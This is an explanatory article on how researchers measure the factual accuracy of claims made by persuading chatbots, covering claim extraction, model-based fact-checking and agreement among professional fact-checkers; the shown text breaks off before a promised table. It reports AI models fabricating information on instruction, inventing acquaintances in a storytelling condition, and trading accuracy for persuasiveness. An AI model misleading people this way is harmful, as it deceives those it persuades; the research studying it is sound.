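# Measuring the factual accuracy of claims in AI persuasive messages

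## What does it mean to measure the accuracy of a persuasive message?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue a case in conversation, and social scientists run experiments to measure how much this changes people's opinions. The topics are often political, and a model arguing about politics tends to support its side with figures, events and the findings of studies. Some of this material is wrong, so research teams have begun to measure how much of what the model told people was true, as well as how much their opinions changed.

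Persuasion is fairly simple to measure because participants mark their own opinions on a scale. To measure accuracy, somebody has to decide what in a long chat counts as a claim, who should judge it, and what to do when there isn't enough evidence. Those decisions underlie the much-discussed December 2025 finding that the methods which made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

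That result comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and five universities. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations.

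The other main study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* the same month and tested AI persuasion on voters in three countries. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers. The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants, the Polish one 2,118, and a smaller one on a Massachusetts ballot measure about 500.

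Hause Lin and David Rand are authors of both papers, so where the two agree, the agreement does not come from wholly separate groups.

### The experiment

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. It excludes work that examines only the text and not its effect on a reader. An experiment that measures persuasion in this sense has to observe people.

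Hackenburg and colleagues used a typical method. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each person passed a short writing test, received one political issue at random, rated their view of it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained that view in their own words. People in the treatment group then chatted with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a stance fixed in advance. The chat could run from two to ten turns, and on average it lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rated their view again on the same scale.

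The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points on the 0–100 scale, between people who talked with the persuading AI and a control group who had no persuasive conversation. If the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would be less accurate, because people who answer the same question twice may drift a little without hearing any argument. People are assigned to the groups at random, so the drift should be about the same in both, and subtracting one average from the other removes it.

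In the first of the three experiments, a 200-word message by OpenAI's model GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The comparison group is not always neutral. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, every participant had three rounds of chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers compared these two groups with each other and also measured how each person changed from before to after. Because the two AIs argued in opposite directions, the gap between the groups combines both effects. If each AI moved its listeners by 3 points, the groups would end up 6 points apart. The Massachusetts experiment had a control AI that tried to convince people that cats are better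 than dogs, so the control group also argued with a chatbot, but on a different topic. Effects from different studies should therefore be compared with some care.

Researchers calculate the persuasive effect from participants' answers, so it would be the same even if the AI had made up every figure it cited. To measure accuracy, someone has to check the claims in the transcript against the facts.

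### From a transcript to a figure

An invented example makes the work easier to follow. Suppose an AI that argues for cheaper public transport sends a participant this message:

> After the city halved bus fares in 2022, ridership rose 30% in a year and road deaths fell, because fewer people drove. Any city that copies it will see the same.

The city is fictional, so its facts are stipulated too. It did halve its fares in 2022. Ridership rose 18%, not 30%. Road deaths did fall, but researchers dispute the cause. The available evidence cannot settle the forecast about other cities.

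Measuring the accuracy of this message takes four steps. The first is claim extraction, which means listing the message's fact-checkable claims, the statements that evidence could in principle show to be true or false. The bus message yields perhaps five: the fare cut, the 30% rise, the fall in deaths, the reason for that fall, and the forecast, though it is debatable whether the forecast belongs on the list. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o for this step and extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages. That is fewer than one claim per message, so at least three in ten messages must have yielded none.

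The number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation is called its information density, and it varies widely. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to argue with facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under their other instructions.

Some persuasive text contains almost no factual claims to check. Lin and colleagues told some of their Canadian and Polish chatbots to avoid facts, and one sample reply compares the Canadian candidate Mark Carney to a ship's captain and a gardener. Their Canadian tables imply about 1,500 accuracy ratings for the chatbots with this instruction and 2,978 for the ordinary ones, although the two groups of participants were almost the same size. Presumably many messages from the chatbots told to avoid facts contained no claims to rate.

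The next step is to judge each claim. The judge may be a professional fact-checker, a crowd of ordinary people, or a model checker, which is a language model, usually with access to web search, that rates claims. Both main studies used model checkers for most of the work because there were several hundred thousand claims, too many for people to check. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search and asked it for a short justification and links to its sources. Each claim receives an accuracy score from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

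The fare cut claim is easy to score. The ridership claim is harder because it gets the direction right but the size badly wrong. Two sensible judges who agree on the facts might score it 25 and 60, because they differ on how much credit a partly correct number deserves.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle claims that no judge can settle, and the bus message contains two kinds. Its explanation for the fall in deaths is a contested claim, one on which informed people or good sources disagree. Its forecast is an unverifiable claim, because the evidence that would settle it does not exist. A researcher can drop such claims, give them a middling score, or count them against the speaker. Lin and colleagues tested their model checker on an older set of news articles for which professional fact-checkers could answer "Can't tell". A scale from completely inaccurate to completely accurate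 lacks that option, so a judge who must give a number will seem to have reached a verdict even when the claim can't be settled.

The last step is to combine the verdicts. One way is to average the scores. Another is to report the accuracy share, the proportion of claims that count as accurate, usually those scoring above 50. Across all conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average score of 77 and an accuracy share of 81%. To estimate each model's share, they calculated it within each conversation and then averaged over conversations, which excluded conversations without any claims.

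Suppose the judge marks the ridership figure in the bus message as false. Leaving out the two undecidable claims gives an accuracy of two in three, while counting them as not accurate gives two in five, even though the text and the facts are the same.

### Deception, misleading impressions and weak arguments

A low accuracy score does not show deception, which requires a speaker to try to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. The 30% in the bus message would get the same score whether it came from a garbled source or from an instruction to exaggerate. Experimenters can at least control the instruction. In one arm of their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to supply facts and evidence.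 This small gap could mean either that the model mostly didn't follow the instruction to fabricate or that it was already making many inaccurate claims under the ordinary one.

Lin and colleagues' ratings show that the AI arguing for Trump made less accurate statements than the AI arguing for Harris. In their supplement, they call the pro-Trump AI "much more dishonest", but the ratings only support calling it less accurate. Vargiu and Nai point out in their commentary that both chatbots were instructed to stay fact-based, and they offer another explanation for the gap, an imbalance in what the models "know".

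A misleading claim is literally true but leaves a false impression. If the bus message said only "After the city halved bus fares in 2022, road deaths fell", every word would be correct, but most readers would conclude that the lower fares caused the drop, which the researchers dispute.

A checker that looks for factual errors has little reason to mark down a message that misleads without saying anything false. Lin and colleagues give an example from their data, a passage against a proposal to tax unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold). The model checker gave it 95 out of 100, although its written explanation called the passage "a biased view of the proposal". Being slanted is not quite the same as being misleading, but the slant can have lowered the score by five points at most.

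Finally, argument quality concerns whether the reasons support the conclusion. Correcting the ridership figure to 18% would make the bus message more accurate but wouldn't improve its argument, because one city's experience is weak support for a promise about every city. The error also wouldn't weaken a narrower argument that cheaper fares attract riders, since either figure would be decent support for that.

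An accuracy score should in principle ignore all this, but a model checker's explanations can bring it in. In another of the published examples, the model rated a passage on Trump's trustworthiness at 90, and its stated reasons included that the analysis was "well-balanced and thoughtful", which is praise for the argument. The model also noted that the passage left out the nature of his conviction, which is a matter of completeness. It is hard to tell from the outside how much these considerations affected the score.

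### Reading a correlation

Researchers who use a model to judge accuracy have to show that it judges much as people do, usually by reporting a correlation. A correlation, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 they lie exactly on a falling straight line.

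Hackenburg and colleagues asked two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 of the AI's messages. The average of their two scores for each message had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's rating.

A high correlation between a model's accuracy scores and fact-checkers' scores is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the model could still score every message too high or too low. Suppose fact-checkers score three messages 20, 50 and 80, and a model scores them 40, 70 and 100. The correlation is a perfect 1, but each of the model's scores is 20 points higher. If "accurate" means a score above 50, the fact-checkers rate one message accurate and the model rates two.

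The correlation between two judges' scores also depends on how much the messages vary in accuracy. If the messages range from nonsense to textbook fact, the scores will correlate strongly even if each judge is sometimes off by ten points. But if the messages all deserve about 80, those ten-point errors are as large as any difference between the messages, and the correlation can fall close to zero even though neither judge has become less accurate.

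## How does a conversation become a list of checkable claims?

A fact-checker needs individual statements to look up, but a chat transcript also contains greetings, questions, opinions, stories and sentences that only make sense in light of earlier turns. Whoever extracts the claims has to decide which sentences are checkable, how finely to split them, and how to reword each piece so that a checker who hasn't seen the conversation can understand it.

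### Which sentences count

Most methods for extracting claims were developed outside persuasion research, to study language models that make things up when writing long factual texts. FActScore, published by Sewon Min and colleagues in 2023, is an early and widely copied example. It splits short biographies written by models into "atomic facts" (short statements that each carry one piece of information) and calculates the proportion that Wikipedia supports. Nearly every sentence in a biography is checkable, so the method could treat the whole text as factual claims.

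Persuasive conversation includes sentences that can't be fact-checked. "Cheap buses are a matter of fairness" is an opinion, and "Imagine a nurse who can finally afford to get to work" describes a hypothetical person. *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on evaluating how texts are split into claims, warns that assuming every claim is verifiable can lead to extracting the entire text, including examples and hypotheticals, and unfairly penalising the model that wrote it. The paper filters the claims after the split with VeriScore (Song et al., 2024), a tool that scores only the verifiable claims in a text.

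A filter can also remove too much. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade through storytelling, beginning with a story about someone it had recently spoken to online. The AI had no such acquaintance, so anything it said about this person was made up. Suppose it wrote "I chatted last week with a nurse who spends £200 a month getting to work." A web search couldn't refute this, because nobody can look up the nurse. If the extractor skips the sentence, the invention doesn't affect the accuracy figures, and if the extractor keeps it, the checker has to score a claim it can't investigate. A persuasion strategy that relies on invented people could therefore come out as fairly accurate because its inventions are hard to extract as checkable claims.

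Grammar is also not much help in identifying claims, because questions can contain them. "Did you know that ridership rose 30%?" asserts a figure, and "How many more people have to die before the council acts?" assumes that the council has done nothing. An extractor that looks only for plain statements would miss both claims.

### How finely to split them

Take the invented bus message again:

> After the city halved bus fares in 2022, ridership rose 30% in a year and road deaths fell, because fewer people drove. Any city that copies it will see the same.

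The true rise in ridership was 18%. Suppose also that traffic counts confirm that fewer people drove. An extractor that splits coarsely might list two claims:

1. After the city halved bus fares in 2022, ridership rose 30% in a year and road deaths fell, because fewer people drove.
2. Any city that copies the fare cut will see the same results.

An extractor that splits as finely as it can might list eleven:

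| Claim | What the facts show |
|---|---|
| The city cut its bus fares. | True |
| The city cut its bus fares by half. | True |
| The cut happened in 2022. | True |
| Ridership rose after the cut. | True |
| Ridership rose by 30%. | False |
| The rise happened within a year. | True |
| Road deaths fell after the cut. | True |
| Fewer people drove. | True |
| Road deaths fell because fewer people drove. | Disputed |
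| Any city that halves its bus fares will see ridership rise. | Unsettled |
| Any city that halves its bus fares will see road deaths fall. | Unsettled |

With the coarse list, the checker has to give one score to a sentence that contains a wrong figure, a disputed cause and several true details. The fine list isolates the wrong figure, but it also inflates the speaker's count of true claims. "The city cut its bus fares" counts as a true claim even though "The city cut its bus fares by half" already implies it. Even the exaggerated ridership figure adds two true claims, that ridership rose and that it did so within a year.

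Splitting can also remove the links between statements. If the extractor shortens the claim about road deaths to "Road deaths fell", the misleading hint in the word "after" disappears and the checker sees only a correct statistic.

Neither list is the correct one, but the choice between them can affect the results. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, cite earlier studies in which fact-checking performance depended on how the text was split. A single splitting rule may also treat writing styles differently, which could distort comparisons between AI models. An extractor that tends to make one claim per sentence would find one claim in the first sentence of the bus message, but it might find five if another model put the same content into five bullet points.

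### Making a claim stand on its own

A checker usually receives one claim at a time, so each claim has to include its own context. Researchers call rewriting a claim this way decontextualisation. Missing context is a fairly small problem in a biography, where "she" nearly always means the subject. SAFE, a 2024 method from Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind for checking longer answers on many topics, has a separate step in which a model rewrites each fact to be self-contained before searching Google for evidence.

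In the bus message, the extractor has to replace "the city" with the city's name. If the participant named the city two turns earlier, an extractor that reads the whole conversation can fill it in. An extractor that reads only this message must either leave the claim too vague to check or guess the city, which may turn a true statement about one city into a false statement about another.

Adding too much context also causes problems. The message promises that other cities "will see the same", and the extractor has to decide what "the same" means. "Any city that halves its fares will see ridership rise" is a forecast that nobody can check yet. "Any city that halves its fares will see ridership rise 30% in a year" is much easier to reject, because the only city in the example didn't see that increase. The speaker arguably meant something between the two. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) proposed giving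 a claim enough context to stand alone and as little more as possible. *DecMetrics* adopts the simpler rewriting method from their paper.

Metropolitansky and Larson built an extraction method called Claimify that produces a claim only when the extracting model is confident it has read the source correctly. This avoids wrong guesses but shortens the list of claims. This is probably a good tradeoff for researchers who only measure whether the claims are true. It is less suitable when they also measure the number of claims, as they do for information density, because a persuading model that writes ambiguously would seem to make fewer claims.

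### The prompt behind 466,769 claims

Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o do all of the extraction, using a prompt of about 200 words printed in their supplement. The prompt asked for all claims "in their most complete form", including, where applicable, the place or jurisdiction, the time, the source the speaker had named, and any nearby qualification that affected the meaning. It told GPT-4o to avoid phrases like "the proposal" or "your area", so that each claim would make sense outside the passage. GPT-4o had to return a numbered list, or an empty one if the message contained nothing fact-checkable.

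The place matters because the researchers told the model checker to use British evidence if a claim mentioned the UK. If GPT-4o dropped the country during extraction, the checker might compare a British statistic with an American one.

The prompt doesn't specify how finely to split claims. The phrase "most complete form" and the four things to keep encourage long claims with their details attached, so the bus message would probably yield closer to two claims than eleven. The average of 0.7 claims per message is consistent with this, though the AI's greetings and questions must also have lowered the average. The version of GPT-4o that made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts must have averaged three or four per message if its chats were of typical length.

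The prompt explicitly excludes only statements that are "very obvious or extremely common knowledge". It doesn't mention opinions, forecasts, hypotheticals or stories, so whether those count depends on how GPT-4o interprets "fact-checkable". The exclusion is sensible because it keeps a model from improving its accuracy by repeating that London is in England. But almost all the excluded statements are true, so the remaining list is probably somewhat less accurate than everything the AI asserted. The list also depends on what GPT-4o treats as common knowledge.

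If an extracted claim keeps the source the speaker cited, the checker has to verify something different. "Halving fares raised ridership by 18%" is true if ridership rose by 18%. "A 2023 university study found that halving fares raised ridership by 18%" is true only if the study exists and found that. In the condition that stressed facts and evidence, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to "cite specific studies and expert opinions", so claims with a named source were presumably more common there. A correct figure attributed to an invented study would count as an error in that condition, but the same figure without the study would not.

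A more serious limitation is that GPT-4o worked on one message at a time. The prompt has a slot for the message text but none for the earlier turns or the political issue under discussion. If the AI named a proposal in its opening message and wrote "This would save £2 billion a year" in its fourth, GPT-4o was instructed to be specific but may have had no way to identify what "this" referred to. A reply such as "You're right about that", which endorses something false that the participant said, would yield no claim. An AI that repeated one figure in three messages could also contribute three claims, because Hackenburg and colleagues describe no step that removes repeats.

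Two further lines in the prompt look like leftovers from trial and error. One tells GPT-4o not to mention that it is an AI trained on data up to October 2023, presumably to keep disclaimers out of the list. The other asks for its "most truthful fact-check", which belongs to the checking step. Taken literally, this could lead GPT-4o to correct a wrong figure while copying it, so that the checker would receive, for example, 18% where the persuading AI had written 30%. There is no evidence that this happened. Outside researchers could check by comparing the extracted claims with the original messages, but they would need special access because the team withholds the raw conversation logs for privacy reasons.

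### Testing the list

There is no agreed way to tell a good list of claims from a bad one. Metropolitansky and Larson noted this in February 2025 and proposed two tests. The first measures, in fine detail, how much of the source text the claims capture. The second checks whether each claim contains all the context it needs, and counts missing context as a fault if it would change the result of a fact-check. In a claim about a city's fare cut, omitting the city's name would be a fault, but omitting the month the cut began probably would not.

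Nine months later, the tools for such tests were still incomplete. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) studies automatic ways to score a list of claims, including one that uses a language model as the judge. The judge doesn't yet explicitly assess whether a claim is worth checking or can be understood on its own, and the paper leaves both for future work. If the judge did assess them, researchers could compare extraction methods without first paying people to write reference lists.

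Hackenburg and colleagues used a simpler test. The two professional fact-checkers who rated the 198 messages in the validation sample also counted the claims in them. GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with the average of the two checkers' counts. That is a strong result, but the correlation was 0.93 with one checker's counts and 0.69 with the other's. The two checkers' counts had a correlation of 0.78 with each other.

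So GPT-4o agreed with one professional more closely than the other professional did. It seems to count claims about as well as a person does. But the two professionals also seem to have rather different ideas of what a claim is, with GPT-4o applying one of them. Two checkers are too few to show whose idea is more typical.

The test also doesn't show whether the judges found the same claims, since two judges can each find five claims in a message and have only three in common. A correlation wouldn't reveal a consistent undercount, so it doesn't establish that 466,769 is about the right total. All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, so the test can't show whether the extractor treats the writing styles of different models alike.

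### What participants felt they had learned

Hackenburg and colleagues noted that GPT-4o and the human fact-checkers might share a bias in counting claims, for example because of how a message is written. They therefore repeated their analyses of information and persuasion with a measure that involved no counting. After each conversation, participants had rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" from 0 to 100. The researchers used this rating, which they called perceived informativeness, in place of the claim counts, and they describe the results as substantively identical.

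The two measures do agree when the comparison is between instructions. In the third experiment, telling the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence added 7.9 claims per conversation and raised participants' sense of having learned a lot by 6.9 points.

They agree much less on comparisons between models. The table compares three other models in the same experiment with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in conversations where the AI had any instruction except the one to use facts and evidence.

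| Model | Claims per conversation | "I feel like I learned a lot" (points) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | +6.5 | +5.2 | +3.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | +5.3 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| Grok-3 | +10.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

xAI's Grok-3 made by far the most extra claims, but its participants did not report learning clearly more, and its effect on their opinions was not clearly larger. The mismatch was larger when models were instructed to use facts and evidence. Grok-3 then made about 24 more claims than the older GPT-4o, but participants rated their learning only about 2 points higher.

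One explanation is that people stop taking in new facts after a certain number, so Grok-3's extra claims were real but had no effect. Another is that GPT-4o splits Grok-3's writing into more claims, so some of the extra claims come from the extraction. The published figures are consistent with both. Having people count the claims in a sample of Grok-3's messages would help to decide between them, but the validation sample didn't include any of those messages.

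Perceived informativeness, however, puts the three models in the same order as their persuasive effects. This could be because it captures the information that matters better than a count does, but the order of the questionnaire suggests another reason. Participants rated their opinion again, saw their old and new ratings side by side with a statement of how their attitude had changed, explained why, and only then said how much they had learned. Someone who has just seen that their opinion moved by 15 points, and has just written down a reason for it, may well conclude that they learned something. If so, part of the agreement between perceived informativeness and persuasion comes from the order of the questions.

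Asking participants how well informed they feel cannot replace claim extraction as a measure of accuracy, because a participant who believed a false claim that ridership rose 30% would feel just as well informed as one who heard the true figure.

### Scoring the whole message

A researcher can also skip the list of claims and give each AI message a single accuracy score. Lin and colleagues came closer to this approach. They scored what they call "AI statements", and their published examples are passages of argument with one score each. The ordinary chatbots in their Canadian experiment received roughly four ratings per participant, about what one would expect if each rating covered a whole message.

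Checking the whole message at once avoids most of the difficulties above. Nobody has to decide whether the message contains two claims or eleven, and the checker reads each sentence in context. It sees "After the city halved bus fares, road deaths fell" together with "because fewer people drove", so a careful checker can object to the causal story as well as to the figures. This method also takes much less computing, since the checker runs once per message.

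A judge who gives the bus message a single accuracy score has to decide privately, without a rule, how to weigh a wrong figure against a correct date, a disputed cause and a forecast. A judge who thinks the ridership figure is central to the argument might give the message 30, while another who sees one slip among many correct details might give it 70. In a longer message, a single invented statistic can have almost no effect on the score if the other sentences are true. With a list of claims, others can at least inspect and change the weighting.

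Scoring whole messages also produces no count of claims, so a researcher can't tell whether an AI became less accurate because it got a larger share of its facts wrong or because it included more facts. Researchers also still have to decide what is checkable, because someone must set aside the messages with nothing to rate, as presumably happened with Lin and colleagues' chatbots that avoided facts.

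Hackenburg and colleagues had their two fact-checkers score each claim they found and then the message overall. These scores could be used to measure how far a fact-checker's overall score for a message differs from the average of their claim scores. That would also give some idea of how to compare an average claim score of 77 out of 100 with a whole-message score of 77, which may not mean the same thing.

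## How far do professional fact-checkers agree?

Researchers test how well a crowd or a language model judges claims by comparing its scores with a reference verdict from one or more professional fact-checkers. But professionals often disagree about the same claim, which limits how accurate any other judge can appear.

### From claim to label

Fact-checkers at news organisations begin by choosing a claim. PolitiFact, an American organisation that rates political statements, looks for significant statements that contain a verifiable fact, leave a misleading impression or are likely to spread, according to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023). FactCheck.org, also American, typically stops work on a claim once it appears to be true. The published verdicts are therefore a poor sample of what politicians say. In experiments, researchers usually choose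 the claims for the fact-checkers.

The fact-checker next researches the claim. For the claim in the invented bus message that ridership rose 30%, a fact-checker would try to trace the speaker's source for the figure, then look for the most direct independent evidence, such as the bus operator's passenger counts. Hard numbers are among the easiest things to check. Where there are none, the National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality* advises turning to academic experts or non-partisan bodies such as the US Congressional Budget Office. The fact-checker also has to make sure that the evidence measures the same thing as the claim, for instance that both cover the same year and routes.

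Professional fact-checkers working for an experiment may check claims less thoroughly than usual. In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, researchers who compared crowds with professionals explain that their professionals only searched the internet because the usual process, which can include calling original sources, cost too much. Fact-checkers also have no original source to call about a chatbot's claim, because a language model can't reliably identify the source of a figure.

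Finally, the fact-checker picks a label. PolitiFact has six, from "true" to "pants on fire", and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column gives a false or misleading statement one to four Pinocchios. The exaggerated ridership figure, which two judges could score quite differently on a 0–100 scale, could likewise get either "half true" or "mostly false" here. Poynter (2017), an institute that trains journalists, called this step "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and warned that editors' judgement may drift over the years.

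### One fact-checker and 128 claims

Some persuasion studies rely on a single professional fact-checker. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. They instructed the model to persuade each person out of the belief by answering the evidence that person had given. After three rounds of conversation, belief had fallen by about 20%, and it was still lower two months later.

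Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims that the model made in example conversations from each of the 11 major groups of conspiracy theories in their data. The fact-checker rated 127 claims as "true", one as "misleading" and none as "false", and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of the claims.

Finding no false claims among the 128 is good evidence that the model was not making things up on a large scale. If the claims were a random sample, a model with an error rate of 2.3% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of producing no false ones. But Costello and colleagues chose the conversations as representative examples, not at random, and claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together.

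One rater also can't show that the ratings are reliable. A fact-checker who accepts nearly everything could also rate 127 of the 128 claims "true". A second fact-checker would have been of limited help because the ratings hardly vary. If the second had rated all 128 claims "true", the two would have agreed on 99% of them, but two people who always wrote "true" without checking would have agreed even more often. A better test would be to mix in some claims already known to be false and see whether the fact-checker caught them.

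The task also favoured accuracy. Someone who argues against a popular conspiracy theory usually has the evidence on their side, much of it already collected in published debunkings. A model assigned a political stance, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, must sometimes defend the side with the weaker evidence. In 1.2% of Costello and colleagues' conversations, the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments on people, so the model was told to argue against a true belief. Those conversations would have been a harder test of its honesty, but they were so rare that few of the 128 claims can have come from them.

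In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added stray rows to the study's public dataset. They posted corrected data that September, with 748 participants in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and say the findings hold. The errors concern the participants, not the claims, so they have no obvious bearing on the 128 ratings.

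### Three fact-checkers and 207 news links

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who both worked on that study, had helped to show three years earlier why relying on a single rater is risky. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked three professionals to judge the same 207 news articles, mainly to have a benchmark for laypeople's ratings. Facebook supplied the pool of articles, using software that favoured posts that were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or seemed likely to be false.

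Allen and colleagues recruited the three fact-checkers on Upwork, a website for freelancers, where they had logged over 2,000 hours of fact-checking between them. Each read every article in full, researched what they took to be its central claim, and chose "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure". They also rated the article on seven scales, such as accuracy, reliability and objectivity, which the researchers averaged into one score. Because two of the scales concern objectivity and bias, the score measures somewhat more than factual accuracy.

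All three fact-checkers first rated the same 20 articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and discussed their larger disagreements. The researchers report that these were "real, reasoned disagreements", not carelessness. The fact-checkers then rated the rest independently. At 30 minutes per claim, one person would need over a century of full-time work to check all the claims that Hackenburg and colleagues extracted.

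The three fact-checkers' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. The average was 0.56 for the 109 political articles and 0.69 for the other 98. All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, only two agreed on 42.0%, and each chose a different label for the remaining 8.7%.

It follows that a typical pair chose the same label about 63% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, because two people who label at random still match now and then. A statistic called kappa (κ) corrects for this:

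κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Allen and colleagues report a κ of 0.38, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement. They describe this κ as only "fair" agreement and conclude that nobody should certify a claim based on one fact-checker's judgment.

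### Comparing fact-checking organisations

Freelancers on a fixed task might agree less than established organisations with written standards and editors. Several studies have compared the organisations' published verdicts and reached conclusions ranging from little agreement to almost complete agreement, mostly because the studies count agreement differently.

Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The archived web article *Fact checking* gives her counts. PolitiFact had published 1,178 fact-checks and the *Post* 325, and only 77 statements appeared in both. The two gave 49 of these statements the same rating and another 22 close ratings.

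The two organisations gave identical ratings 64% of the time, and identical or close ratings 92% of the time. An early draft of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put κ at 0.52, which Lim called much lower than social scientists accept when they classify material. Allen and colleagues cite 0.47 from the published version. The 92% is fairly reassuring for a reader who wants to know whether both organisations would call a statement broadly true, but a researcher who needs a precise score has more reason to worry about the 64%.

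The largest comparison suggests the opposite. For *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected more than 22,000 articles by PolitiFact and Snopes, a website best known for investigating rumours, and used software to pair claims with similar wording. The software matched 749 Snopes claims to PolitiFact claims, and the two ratings were identical for 69.6% of these pairs. Agreement rose only to 74.2% when the researchers merged "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false". They then read the 228 pairs whose original ratings differed and sorted them by the cause of the difference.

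| Cause of the different ratings | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more labels | 98 | Snopes can use "satire" or "miscaptioned", and PolitiFact has no such label |
| Different focus | 59 | Did Congress give itself a 21% pay rise? Snopes chose "false", PolitiFact "mostly false" |
| Not the same claim | 57 | "Five people died" in the 2021 Capitol riot (true) and "only one person died" (false) |
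| Different dates | 13 | Snopes called a rumour "unproven", and PolitiFact called it "false" three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | The two disagreed over whom Ben Carson meant by "anyone" in a column on voter fraud |

On this basis, Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations contradicted each other only once in 749 pairs. That is a fair count of how often they reached opposite conclusions about the facts, but it overstates how similarly they would score a claim. In the pay-rise example, they agreed that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact was a little more lenient because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

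The researchers looked for mismatched claims only among the pairs whose ratings disagreed. Leaving out the 57 mismatches they found raises the rate of identical ratings to about 75%. But some of the 521 pairs with identical ratings may also be mismatches. Most published fact-checks rate claims false, so two different claims can easily get the same rating.

The choice of statements has an even stronger effect in the study by Markowitz and colleagues, which compared ratings of Donald Trump's statements as president. Lim had found that both organisations checked only one statement in ten, whereas Markowitz and colleagues found that the *Post*'s list included 77.4% of the statements PolitiFact checked. The overlap was larger because the *Post* had tried to record every false or misleading thing Trump said in office, and its list ran to 30,573 entries.

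The researchers found only moderate agreement on how deceptive a statement was, but nearly complete agreement on whether it was false or misleading at all. The second result is partly due to the study's design, because the *Post*'s database contained no true statements and the main comparison used only the 513 that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. The two fact-checkers could therefore flatly contradict each other almost only on the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true", and the researchers searched the *Post*'s list for those separately.

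Agreement also depends on the topic. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser, in which three organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. They also report that Lim found good agreement on obvious truths and falsehoods, but less on statements in between. Many claims in a persuasive conversation are probably in between, because a speaker trying to persuade has more reason to exaggerate a real figure than to say something absurd.

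The studies are fairly consistent on how often two professionals choose the same label. The rate was about 63% among Allen and colleagues' freelancers, 64% in Lim's comparison and 70% in Lee and colleagues' comparison. The rates aren't strictly comparable because the number of labels differs, but none of them is evidence that the big organisations agree much more closely than the freelancers did.

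### The ceiling on any validation

Even if a model checker judged every article perfectly, its scores would not exactly match those of Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers, because the fact-checkers disagree with each other. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 can be used to work out how close the match could be.

Treat each fact-checker's score as the sum of two parts. One part is what the fact-checkers have in common, which ideally is the article's true accuracy. The other is the individual's own error. If the errors are independent and equally large for everyone, the correlation *r* between two fact-checkers equals the share of the variation in their scores that comes from the common part. Averaging the scores of *k* fact-checkers leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the error by *k*. The reliability of the average,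 meaning the share of its variation that comes from the common part, is then

reliability = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For three fact-checkers whose scores have a correlation of 0.62, the reliability of the average score is 3 × 0.62 / (1 + 2 × 0.62) = 0.83. A perfect checker's scores contain only the common part, so their correlation with the average is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.91. The table repeats the calculation for other panel sizes and for Allen and colleagues' two kinds of article.

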